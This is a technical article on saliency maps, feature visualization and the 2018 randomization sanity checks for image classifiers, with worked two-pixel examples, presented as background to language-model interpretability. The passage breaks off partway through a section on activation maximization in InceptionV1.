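# Saliency maps and feature visualization as forerunners of language-model interpretability

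## Two questions researchers asked of image classifiers

Saliency maps and feature visualization are two families of methods for finding out what a trained neural network does with its input. Researchers developed them for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "dog". A saliency map is a heat map over one picture that highlights the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive. A feature visualization is an artificial picture, optimized step by step to make a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible.

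Both belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but the procedure finds the network's internal settings, so a network can work very well without anyone knowing how. In 2012, a convolutional network won the ImageNet classification contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. A year later, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was still "little insight" into how such models perform so well, and warned that without that insight the search for better models comes down to trial and error.

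### Classifiers and language models in outline

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with three values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. A convolutional network turns this grid into scores through a sequence of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. In an example from Desai and Li's (2025) university lecture slides, a 5 by 5 pixel filter moves across a 32 by 32 pixel image and produces a 28 by 28 grid of results. Six filters produce six such grids, called channels, and the next layer treats the stack as a new image. A unit is any internal component whose output a researcher can read, such as a channel or a single neuron within it, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

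A simple non-linear step comes between these layers. It is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without such a step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

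TU Delft's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* (2023), a course handout, describes the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Differentiable means that the score changes at a definite rate when any input number goes up a little. The gradient is the list of these rates. The backpropagation algorithm computes it in one backward pass, from the score down to the pixels. At each ReLU, the gradient passes through if the ReLU's input was positive and stops otherwise. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to improve them, while both interpretability methods keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the image.

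Language models such as GPT-3 use the transformer architecture, which takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a logit for every token that might come next. Each token enters as a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, taking weighted sums, applying a non-linear function and taking weighted sums again. The neurons inside the MLP are the closest equivalent to the units in an image classifier.

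Text also differs from images in that a token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, which matters for any method built on small changes to the input. The residual stream has no obvious units. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate its coordinates, along with every weight matrix that touches it, without changing what the model does, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

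### Attribution and feature visualization

In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described two major threads of research that were taking shape. In attribution, researchers ask which part of an example is responsible for the network's response to it. In feature visualization, they ask what a network, or a part of one, is "looking for", and they answer by generating examples. For a single unit, this means finding which inputs make its numerical output large. The terms were not yet settled in 2017, and Olah and colleagues note that some of the literature had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

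Four years earlier, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) had used the gradient of the class score to address both questions in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, with a network they trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. To picture a class, they started from a blank image and repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that raises the score. They maximized S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the class score of an image I, ‖I‖² is the sum of its squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps those values from growing without limit. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had introduced the basic procedure in 2009 for networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score to the probability because a probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, and the images they got from probabilities were less clear.

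Unlike the class picture, the saliency map is specific to one photograph. They left that image unchanged and computed the gradient of the class score once. They justified this by starting with a model whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, in which the size of each weight is a fair measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but it behaves approximately like one for images very close to the original, with the gradient at the original image in the role of w. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour.

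Both questions can be asked about more than the class score, and other methods can answer them. Researchers can study what activates a single neuron, a channel or a whole layer, and Olah and colleagues mostly chose channels. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output to find which regions mattered, and they used a separate technique to show what activates a given channel.

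Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where the task is to draw a box around the object. Their error was 46.4%, well behind the winner's 29.9%, but the winner had trained for the task, while their network had seen only image labels. They also beat their own entry from the year before, a fully supervised system with an error of 50.0%. The maps clearly carry information about where objects are, but the contest did not measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. A map that only picked out prominent shapes might also do respectably, whether or not the network relied on those pixels.

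### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the difference concrete. Let the image have two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Let there be two hidden units and one class score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

S = 2·h1 + h2

For the image (1, 0.5), both units have activation 0.5, so S = 1.5. A small increase in x1 raises both h1, which counts double, and h2, so the score rises at a rate of 2 + 1 = 3. A small increase in x2 raises h1 and lowers h2, so the rate is 2 − 1 = 1. The saliency map is the gradient, (3, 1). Near this image, the score is three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

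The map holds only near this image. Four inputs cover every combination of active and inactive units:

| Image (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | S | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (3, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | (2, 2) |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (1, −1) |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

At (0.5, 0.2), brightening the second pixel lowers the score, but taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, hides this. The gradient also predicts the effect of large changes poorly. Starting from (1, 0.5), it predicts that blacking out the first pixel will lower the score by 3, but the actual drop is 1.5 because both units switch off halfway. Covering the pixel and running the network again would have shown the actual drop.

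More seriously, the map does not show the paths through which the pixels affect the score. The map's value of 1 for the second pixel is the sum of a positive effect through h1 and a negative effect through h2, but the map contains only the total. A network with no hidden units, S = 3·x1 + x2 − 2, gives the same score and saliency map for this image, so someone with only the map could not distinguish the two networks.

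Within the square of allowed images, h2 responds most strongly when the first pixel is fully bright and the second fully dark, because that maximizes x1 − x2. Its feature visualization is therefore (1, 0), where its activation is 1. This identifies h2 as a detector of contrast between the pixels, and the result does not depend on any particular image. The feature visualization of h1 is (1, 1), with both pixels fully bright.

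The picture of h2 does not show how the network uses h2, though. It does not show that h2 counts half as much as h1 in the score, or that h2 supplied a third of the score at (1, 0.5). A picture of the whole class does not show this either, because S is largest at (1, 1), where h2 is 0. The optimum also does not determine how the unit responds to other inputs. A unit that computes ReLU(x1 − 3·x2) has the same visualization, (1, 0), but its activation at (1, 0.5) is 0, while that of h2 is 0.5. The picture also depends on the constraint. If the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues replaces the square, with λ set to 0.5, the best input for h2 becomes (1, −1). With real images, the choice of constraint, or regularization, determines much of what the viewer sees.

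Researchers can also study h2 without optimization by finding the real images that activate it most, a method called dataset examples. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization has the advantage of separating what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Suppose a third pixel were bright in every photograph in which the first one was. It would be bright in all the top dataset examples for h2, and a researcher might mistake it for part of what h2 detects. Optimization would not change that pixel, because h2 does not depend on it. However, dataset examples can show weak and moderate activations as well as extreme ones, while optimization usually gives a single extreme case. Olah and colleagues also concede that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

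Anyone who can read the three formulas needs neither method, because the formulas show what each unit responds to and how that unit affects the score. A real classifier's formulas are also available, but they have millions of weights, and no one can understand them just by reading them.

### Unequal reputations

The two lines of research started at about the same time and have fared very differently. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) write that "interpretation" and "explanation" most often meant saliency methods in the era of image classifiers. After the arrival of large models pretrained on general tasks, the words came to mean mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its internal components and how they interact. Davies and Khakzar compare saliency to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only stimulus and response.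 The comparison is a little unfair to gradient methods, whose calculations run through every weight in the network, but it is right that the results describe inputs and outputs.

Surveys of the field now rank feature visualization above saliency methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the Distill work on feature visualization, and the circuits research that grew out of it, "laid the foundation" of modern mechanistic interpretability. They consider saliency methods useful for triage and debugging but insufficient on their own for explaining internal computation. They also repeat a 2018 finding from randomization tests that some of these methods are insensitive to the parameters of the model they are supposed to explain.

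The 2018 tests suggest that saliency maps lost standing and feature visualization became a foundation for later work because of the evidence, but the questions the two methods addressed may have mattered more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier research by the question it asked. It places saliency maps under "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and feature visualization under the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems, which is the one that interests people who study general-purpose language models. A simpler possible explanation is that researchers best remember the work their own field grew out of. Chris Olah is the first author of the Distill article and an author of the 2021 paper on transformers, which is presented as a successor to the work on vision models.

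The contrast between the two methods is also less clean than their reputations suggest. Sharkey and colleagues list dataset examples, attribution and synthesized inputs together as ways to find out what makes a component activate, and they raise objections to each. They cite studies in which natural examples may have been more useful for interpretation than synthesized inputs. Barez and colleagues note that saliency methods can also be applied to internal representations, where they begin to overlap with mechanistic methods.

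Techniques, concepts and standards of evidence can carry over from image classifiers to language models in different senses. A technique is a procedure that researchers can repeat on a new model, such as computing the gradient of a score with respect to the input, or optimizing an input to excite a unit. It has carried over if researchers run substantially the same computation on language models and learn something from it. A concept is a way of describing what is inside a network, such as the idea that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. A concept can remain useful after researchers stop using the technique that suggested it. A standard of evidence is a test that an explanation must pass before anyone should believe it, and researchers can keep using the test after a method fails it.

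Each of the eight cases below needs separate judgments about technique, concept and standard of evidence, and resemblance alone can't settle any of them. For example, sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. They continue the search for features that began with images of what neurons respond to, but Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

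## Guided backpropagation and the 2018 randomization tests

The saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced takes only one backward pass, but for a deep network and a real photograph it tends to look like noise loosely concentrated around the object. Over the next few years, researchers proposed a series of methods that produced cleaner maps, and mostly judged the results by eye. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some of the cleanest maps hardly changed.

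### Six ways to compute a map

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is |∂S/∂x|, the absolute value of the gradient of the class score S with respect to the image x. It measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the score.

Gradient times input is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the score. It multiplies the gradient by the image entry by entry, giving x ⊙ ∂S/∂x. If a model only takes a weighted sum, S = w·x, the product of a pixel and its weight is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. This can fail when units have thresholds. Take again the network with two pixels, whose units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and whose score is S = 2·h1 + h2. For the image (1, 0.5), the score is 1.5 and the gradient is (3, 1), so gradient times input gives (3, 0.5). These add up to 3.5, more than twice the score.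 Near this image the network computes 3·x1 + x2 − 2, and the products omit the constant −2, which belongs to neither pixel.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan designed integrated gradients in 2017 so that the shares do add up. The method starts from a baseline image x̄ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one, and fades the real image in:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

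α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the formula multiplies it by the total change in each pixel. For the two-pixel network and a black baseline, the images on the path are (α, α/2). The unit h2 is active throughout because α − α/2 is positive, but h1 is active only when 1.5α exceeds 1, which happens after α = 2/3. The gradient is therefore (1, −1) for the first two thirds of the path and (3, 1) for the last third, which averages to (5/3, −1/3). Multiplying by the image gives (5/3, −1/6), which sums to the score of 1.5.

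The shares always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The individual shares depend on the baseline. With a white baseline (1, 1), which scores 2, the same formula gives shares of (0, −0.5). The first pixel now receives nothing because it is as bright in the baseline as in the image.

SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging the maps for N copies of the image, each with its own random disturbance gᵢ: (1/N)·Σ E(x + gᵢ), where E is usually the plain gradient. In the two-pixel network, a small disturbance would not change the gradient, because both units stay active. A deep network has so many units near their thresholds that its gradient can differ sharply between almost identical images, and averaging removes part of that variation.

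Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Let Aᵏ be the grid of activations of channel k in that layer. The method averages the gradient of the score S over the grid to get one weight per channel, αₖ = (1/Z)·Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of positions. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, giving ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ). The grid is much coarser than the image, so the result is a soft patch rather than an outline.

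Guided backpropagation, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues published in 2014, changes the backward pass itself. To let the gradient through a ReLU, it requires not only a positive input, as ordinary backpropagation does, but also a positive gradient arriving from above. If R is the value that arrives and f is the unit's activation, the value passed down is

1[f > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

where each bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The idea is to keep only the paths that raise the score. For the two-pixel network this makes no difference, because both units have positive weights in the score. If h2 counted against the score, so that S = 2·h1 − h2, the gradient at (1, 0.5) would be (1, 3), while guided backpropagation would drop the path through h2 and give (2, 2). Its output is then no longer the gradient of the score.

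Guided backpropagation turns a photograph into a crisp drawing of the object's edges against an empty background. Multiplying this drawing by a Grad-CAM map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the drawing's fine detail with the map's rough location of the object. Both kinds of image look like the explanation a person would want.

### Replacing what the network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a saliency map can help someone debug a network, or find out what relationship between images and labels it has learned, only if the map depends on the network. They therefore removed what the network had learned and checked whether the map changed.

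In the weight tests, the researchers computed maps for a trained network, replaced some of its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again for the same images. Cascading randomization starts at the class scores and works down layer by layer until all the weights are random. Independent randomization replaces the weights in one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which isolates the effect of that layer. In the label test, the researchers trained a second network on the same images with randomly assigned labels. This network could only memorize the labels, so it reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that looks the same for both networks therefore can't reflect any real connection between image and label.

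They tested the convolutional networks Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs and randomized in 17 steps, and Inception v4, trained on X-rays of bones. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the small convolutional network reached 99.2% test accuracy and the fully connected one reached 98.7%. The distribution used for the random weights did not affect the findings.

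"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates histograms of the directions of local edges. To calibrate the measures, the paper compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and the average similarity on each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

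The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed much the same as the cascade randomized the higher layers, even though the first step had already made the class scores meaningless. Some methods also failed the label test, giving similar maps for a network that had learned the classes and one that had memorized random labels.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, similarity to the original map fell when the maps kept their signs, but the shape of the input remained visible in absolute values. This is largely because both methods multiply by the input. A black pixel has the value zero, so gradient times input assigns it zero whatever the network computes, as does integrated gradients with a black baseline. The map of a white digit on a black background can therefore be nonzero only on the digit. Adebayo and colleagues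 examined this effect separately by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients.

The first version of their paper made a stronger claim, that guided backpropagation was completely invariant to the weights. They corrected this after finding a bug. According to the notes to their published code, *sanity checks saliency*, the maps are unaffected by the higher layers but become distorted once randomization reaches the lower ones. Even so, a network with entirely random weights produces a map that looks very similar to the input image. The corrected claim is weaker but more informative, because it locates the failure in the layers that turn visual patterns into a choice of class.

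The best-known comparison is with an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network's output was "bird" will probably mistake the outline for an explanation of that output.

Adebayo and colleagues gave a small example in which the plain gradient also behaves this way. A network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter's weights over the nearby positions where the ReLU is active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. The edges in the map therefore come from the convolution, not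 from anything the network has learned, so the gradient can still produce such artefacts even if it passes the test with a large network.

### Why a random network redraws its input

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had offered an explanation for the failure of guided backpropagation, starting from a different symptom. Using VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet network, they computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, first for the highest-scoring class and then for other classes chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map was almost the same for every class, so it couldn't show why the network preferred "tabby".

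Their argument concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, all with random weights. Take one patch y of the image, as large as a filter, and let the weights of a filter w be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation c. Split w into a part that points along y and a part at right angles to it. Whether the filter is active depends only on the sign of w·y, and therefore only on the part along y. Among active filters, the part at right angles is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages out. The part along y is always positive and does not. If inactive filters count as zero, the average is

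E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

In other words, the average of the active filters is a scaled copy of the patch.

The backward pass multiplies each active filter by V, the weight connecting it to the class score, and adds up the products. V is also random, and independent of w, so the average product is the average of V times the copy of the patch. In the plain gradient, V is negative as often as positive and averages zero, so the copies cancel and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation replaces negative values of V with zero, which leaves a positive average of c/√(2π), so the copies accumulate. Adding up the patches across the image redraws the input. Each class has its own weights V, but their average is the same for every class, which is why the class makes no difference. The formula also scales every patch to the same length, whatever its contrast, so the redrawing should be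 recognizable but not perfect.

The two-pixel network shows the beginning of this effect. For the image (1, 0.5), both units are active, and their weights on the pixels are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose that the learned weights 2 and 1 in the score give way to random signs:

| Weights of h1 and h2 in the score | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
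| (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The gradients cancel exactly, while the guided maps average to (1, 0), which is within about 27 degrees of the image's direction. A real layer has hundreds of filters pointing in many directions, so a single random draw includes enough filters for this averaging to happen within one map.

The number of filters needed grows in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the acceptable error. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, p is 27, and Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters brings the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit sees the whole image, so p is very large. They tried such a layer with 70,000 hidden units on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the guided map was still worse than that of a convolutional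 network with only 64 filters. The small filters of convolutional networks are therefore part of the reason these maps look so good.

The same analysis covers the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to show what activates a channel. Like guided backpropagation, DeconvNet filters the backward signal by sign, but it ignores whether the unit was active. In a random network without max-pooling, this produces noise. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so it mostly selects active units and restores the missing condition. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet picture changed from noise to a recognizable cat.

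The theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are not random, so Nie and colleagues rely on a looser argument and experiments for these. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges. Patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the picture, and higher layers remove more patches, which leaves the outline of the object on a clean background. At the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, the incoming weights of two randomly picked units had almost identical distributions. Nie and colleagues infer that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture from any unit in this layer, so the class affects only the proportions in which these pictures are mixed.

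Three experiments support this. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between maps for two random classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but barely changed the guided map. In the third experiment, they loaded trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the guided map looked the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Randomizing the first convolutional layer alone, however, made the map blurry. The corrected version of the 2018 weight tests shows the same pattern.

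Other methods have the same problem as guided backpropagation. Sixt and two co-authors (2020) tested eight methods that modify the backward pass, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that divide each unit's share of the score among its inputs. Of the eight, only DeepLIFT depended on the weights of the later layers. Their explanation for the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions differs from that of Nie and colleagues. The rule amounts to multiplying by a long chain of matrices without negative entries, which turns almost any starting vector towards the same direction. The starting vector contains the information about the class, so that information is lost as the backward pass approaches the input.

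Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proposed a single explanation for both cases in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that each of these rules removes terms that point away from the current activations, so what remains aligns a little more with the input at every layer. They also relax the assumption of normally distributed weights, since the cancellation at right angles requires only that all directions are equally likely. In their experiments with VGG-16, random weights drawn from a ring worked as well as normally distributed ones, while weights drawn from a cube, which favours the directions of its corners, worked clearly worse.

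In their most useful experiment, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping for example only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. Much of the content disappeared from the maps. If the chain-of-matrices explanation were complete, no change to the top layers should have mattered. It seems that a layer of random weights still passes on a fair mixture of what is below it, which a layer with almost no weights can't do.

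### Signs, tasks and noise

Criticism of the randomization tests began in June 2018, when Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, responded to a shorter predecessor of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The predecessor had compared absolute values, and integrated gradients failed the cascading test. According to the summary of the reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), integrated gradients passes the test when the signs are kept.

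The reply seems right for signed attributions. If a pixel counts as evidence for a class under the trained weights and against it under random ones, its attribution has changed sign, and taking the absolute value hides the change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), by Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues, supports the reply. Every method they examined that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to randomization, and for integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. But published heat maps often show absolute values, which is the version that fails the test.

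Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a more basic objection. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map may well highlight the digit, and a correct map for a trained network should highlight it too. The two maps are then similar because of the images, so we can't use their similarity to judge the method. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, may have a milder form of the same problem.

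They put this in the language of causal inference. The task determines which weights the network learns, and it also determines which images the researcher tests, so it confounds the effect of the weights on the map. The usual remedy is to hold the task fixed, compare, and average over tasks. If E(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, with Mₜ trained on task t and M′ random, the quantity to examine is

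Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only natural tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks with known answers. In one, they erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to name the shape and a second to name the digit. For natural images, they placed two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and let only one determine the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

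On these tasks guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Both methods highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave a visibly different map for a random network. For the image pairs, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's covered both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that such tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other, and may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

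This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights, which is also accepted in the corrected 2018 paper, but it doesn't answer the objection of Nie and colleagues. The shape and digit experiment used a separate network for each question, so the lower layers of each could learn to filter out the irrelevant object. A method that redraws whatever passes through the convolutional layers would succeed here. A harder test would be to produce separate maps for the espresso and the baboon from one network that recognizes both.

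Binder and colleagues looked instead at what earns a good score. In the test, low similarity after randomization counts as success, and one of the usual measures is SSIM, which contains the factor

(2·σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C)

where σAB is the covariance of maps A and B in a small window, σA² and σB² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the score is nearly perfect. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would win. The gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this contributes to the good results of the plain gradient and gradient times input, and to a lesser degree of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

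They also compared the ranking from the randomization test with one from an occlusion test. For 1,000 ImageNet validation images and several networks, they replaced the regions that a map scored highest, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the randomization ranking.

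They argue in part that randomizing a layer changes a network less than it appears to. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When they randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should also change little. They also argue that strong activations below the randomized layers tend to dominate the computation that follows. Suppose that one group of inputs to a unit has activations ten times as large as those of a second group of the same size. Under random weights, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, their theorem gives a chance of about 3% that the weaker group's contribution exceeds it. Zheng and colleagues dispute that strong activations are the cause. They propagated only the weakest tenth of the active units back to the input, and for higher layers the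 resulting maps agreed with the image as well as those from the strongest tenth.

The occlusion result also calls for caution. Blurring parts of a photograph produces an image unlike any in the network's training data, a weakness that Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Guided backpropagation should also do well on the test even if Nie and colleagues are entirely right about it. It draws the edges that activate many units, and blurring those edges will lower the network's confidence in almost any class the object might belong to. A map can therefore identify pixels that the network depends on without helping to explain why it chose one class over another.

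Binder and colleagues seem right to accept randomization as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all, and to object to ranking methods by how similar their maps are before and after randomization.

### What the tests refuted

Passing a randomization test does not show that a saliency method is accurate, but researchers still treat it as if it did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, includes a cascading randomization test. The maps from before and after the weights were randomized had a low correlation, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Maps of random dots would also have had a low correlation. The result only rules out the possibility that the maps are edge drawings that don't depend on the learned weights.

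Even a method that passes the randomization tests and has good mathematical properties may not answer the user's question. In the two-pixel example, making the second pixel slightly brighter raises the score, and blacking it out lowers the score from 1.5 to 1. Yet integrated gradients from a black baseline gives that pixel a share of −1/6, which suggests that it counts against the class. The calculation is correct. The negative share comes from the early part of the path, where the image is so dark that h1 is off and the second pixel only inhibits h2.

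Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, who also helped design the randomization tests, have proved that such cases reflect a general limitation. Their impossibility theorems cover any attribution method that is complete, meaning that the shares add up, and linear, meaning that the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients is one such method. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, a user who tries to infer from these shares how the model responds to a change in a feature may do no better than guessing, because a flexible model can behave in very different ways around the image while the totals along the path stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what to find out, then running the model on inputs that test it directly. For the second pixel, that means evaluating S two or three times.

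This limit is more general than anything the randomization tests found, and it affects methods that passed them. Some attributions may still be useful, because the theorems concern what attributions guarantee across all the models a network could represent, and attributions may be more reliable for a particular trained network. But whoever uses the map has to show that this is true of their network.

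Zheng and colleagues partly defend the failed methods by proposing to read a guided backpropagation map as a picture of the input information the network uses, rather than as a set of pixel scores. They fed such maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's decision stayed close to the original for some images and changed a great deal for others, and the network made more mistakes on the images where it changed. So the maps do carry information about the network. But "uses" overstates the result, because the same method returns nearly the whole image for a random network, which can't be said to use all of it to decide anything. It would be more accurate to say that the maps show what gets through the convolutional layers, which is roughly what Nie and colleagues had called partial image recovery.

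The 2018 work showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not explain why a network chose a class, and that a sensible-looking map is not necessarily trustworthy. The weight tests alone might not have established the first point, given the doubts about tasks and similarity measures, but the maps' insensitivity to the class is independent evidence, and the mathematics explains both results. This evidence does not count against using the gradient to measure local sensitivity, and researchers went on to apply gradients to the internal components of language models. Later work on sparse autoencoders also adapted the randomization test to a very different kind of explanation.

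## Optimized images of neurons in InceptionV1, and how far they can be trusted

The randomization tests of 2018 covered saliency maps but not optimized images of neurons, which stayed in wide use. No one measured how well these images help people predict a hidden unit's behaviour until a group in Tübingen began experiments in 2020. Most of the images and tests use InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It has 6.8 million weights and roughly seven thousand channels, in layers with names such as mixed4a.

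### Climbing from noise to a picture

Researchers call the procedure behind these images activation maximization. Let h(x) be the activation of a unit for the image x. If the unit is a channel, h(x) is usually the average over all its positions. The researcher starts from random noise, computes the gradient of h with respect to the pixels, and changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises h:

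x ← x + η · ∂h/∂x

The number η sets the step size. The researcher then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the step, often thousands of times.

In the two-pixel network, the unit h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) has an activation of 0.1 on the image (0.6, 0.5). The gradient is (1, −1), so with η = 0.1 the first step changes the image to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 0.3. After five steps, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1, the image is (1, 0), the contrast that h2 detects.

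Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced optimized images of neurons in 2009, with almost no constraint on the image. They hoped that the pattern a unit responds to most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing" (quoted in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). But they doubted that units in higher layers would have such simple representations once images became larger.

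In a deep network trained on photographs, unconstrained ascent produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly, not a recognizable picture. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard. The fine patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify them. If the ascent continues long enough, some of what the unit detects also appears, but the fine patterns dominate.

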